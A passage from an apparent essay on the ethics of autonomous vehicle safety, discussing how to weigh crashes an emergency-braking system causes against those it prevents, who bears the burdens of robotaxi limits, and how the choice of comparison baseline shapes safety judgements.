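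The difference between adding and replacing protection raises a question about responsibility, which is whether causing a crash is worse than failing to prevent one. In the invented Honda example, emergency braking prevents 720 crashes and causes 60. Someone who counts all crashes equally would approve it. Someone who thinks causing a crash is 15 times as bad as failing to prevent one would count the 60 as 900 and reject it. The harms and benefits balance at a weight of 12, and anyone who uses a higher weight would reject the system. Both people can accept every figure and still disagree about how much worse it is to cause a crash.

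Limits on use affect who bears the burdens as well as who bears the risks. Suspending a robotaxi service in fog protects people on the road but strands passengers who can't drive. Calling a stop "safe" involves a similar choice if the stop protects the people in the car but endangers those behind it.

Showing that a system fails rarely enough requires deciding at least what failure rate is tolerable, how much confidence is needed, and who has to provide the proof. Engineers can calculate how many trials a 95 percent confidence level requires, but not whether 95 percent is enough when a mistake could kill a bystander. Lohn similarly notes that safety levels have numerical failure rates, even though people assign systems to them largely by qualitative judgement.

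The choice of what to compare a system with can decide the result before anyone collects data. A company might compare its robotaxi with the average for human drivers, including drunk ones, while a critic compares it with the same robotaxi plus radar. The first comparison tests whether the service is better than what people do now, and the second tests whether the company has taken a precaution it could afford. A regulator should make both comparisons and publish the weight it gives each, so that people who would bear the risk can challenge the weighting.
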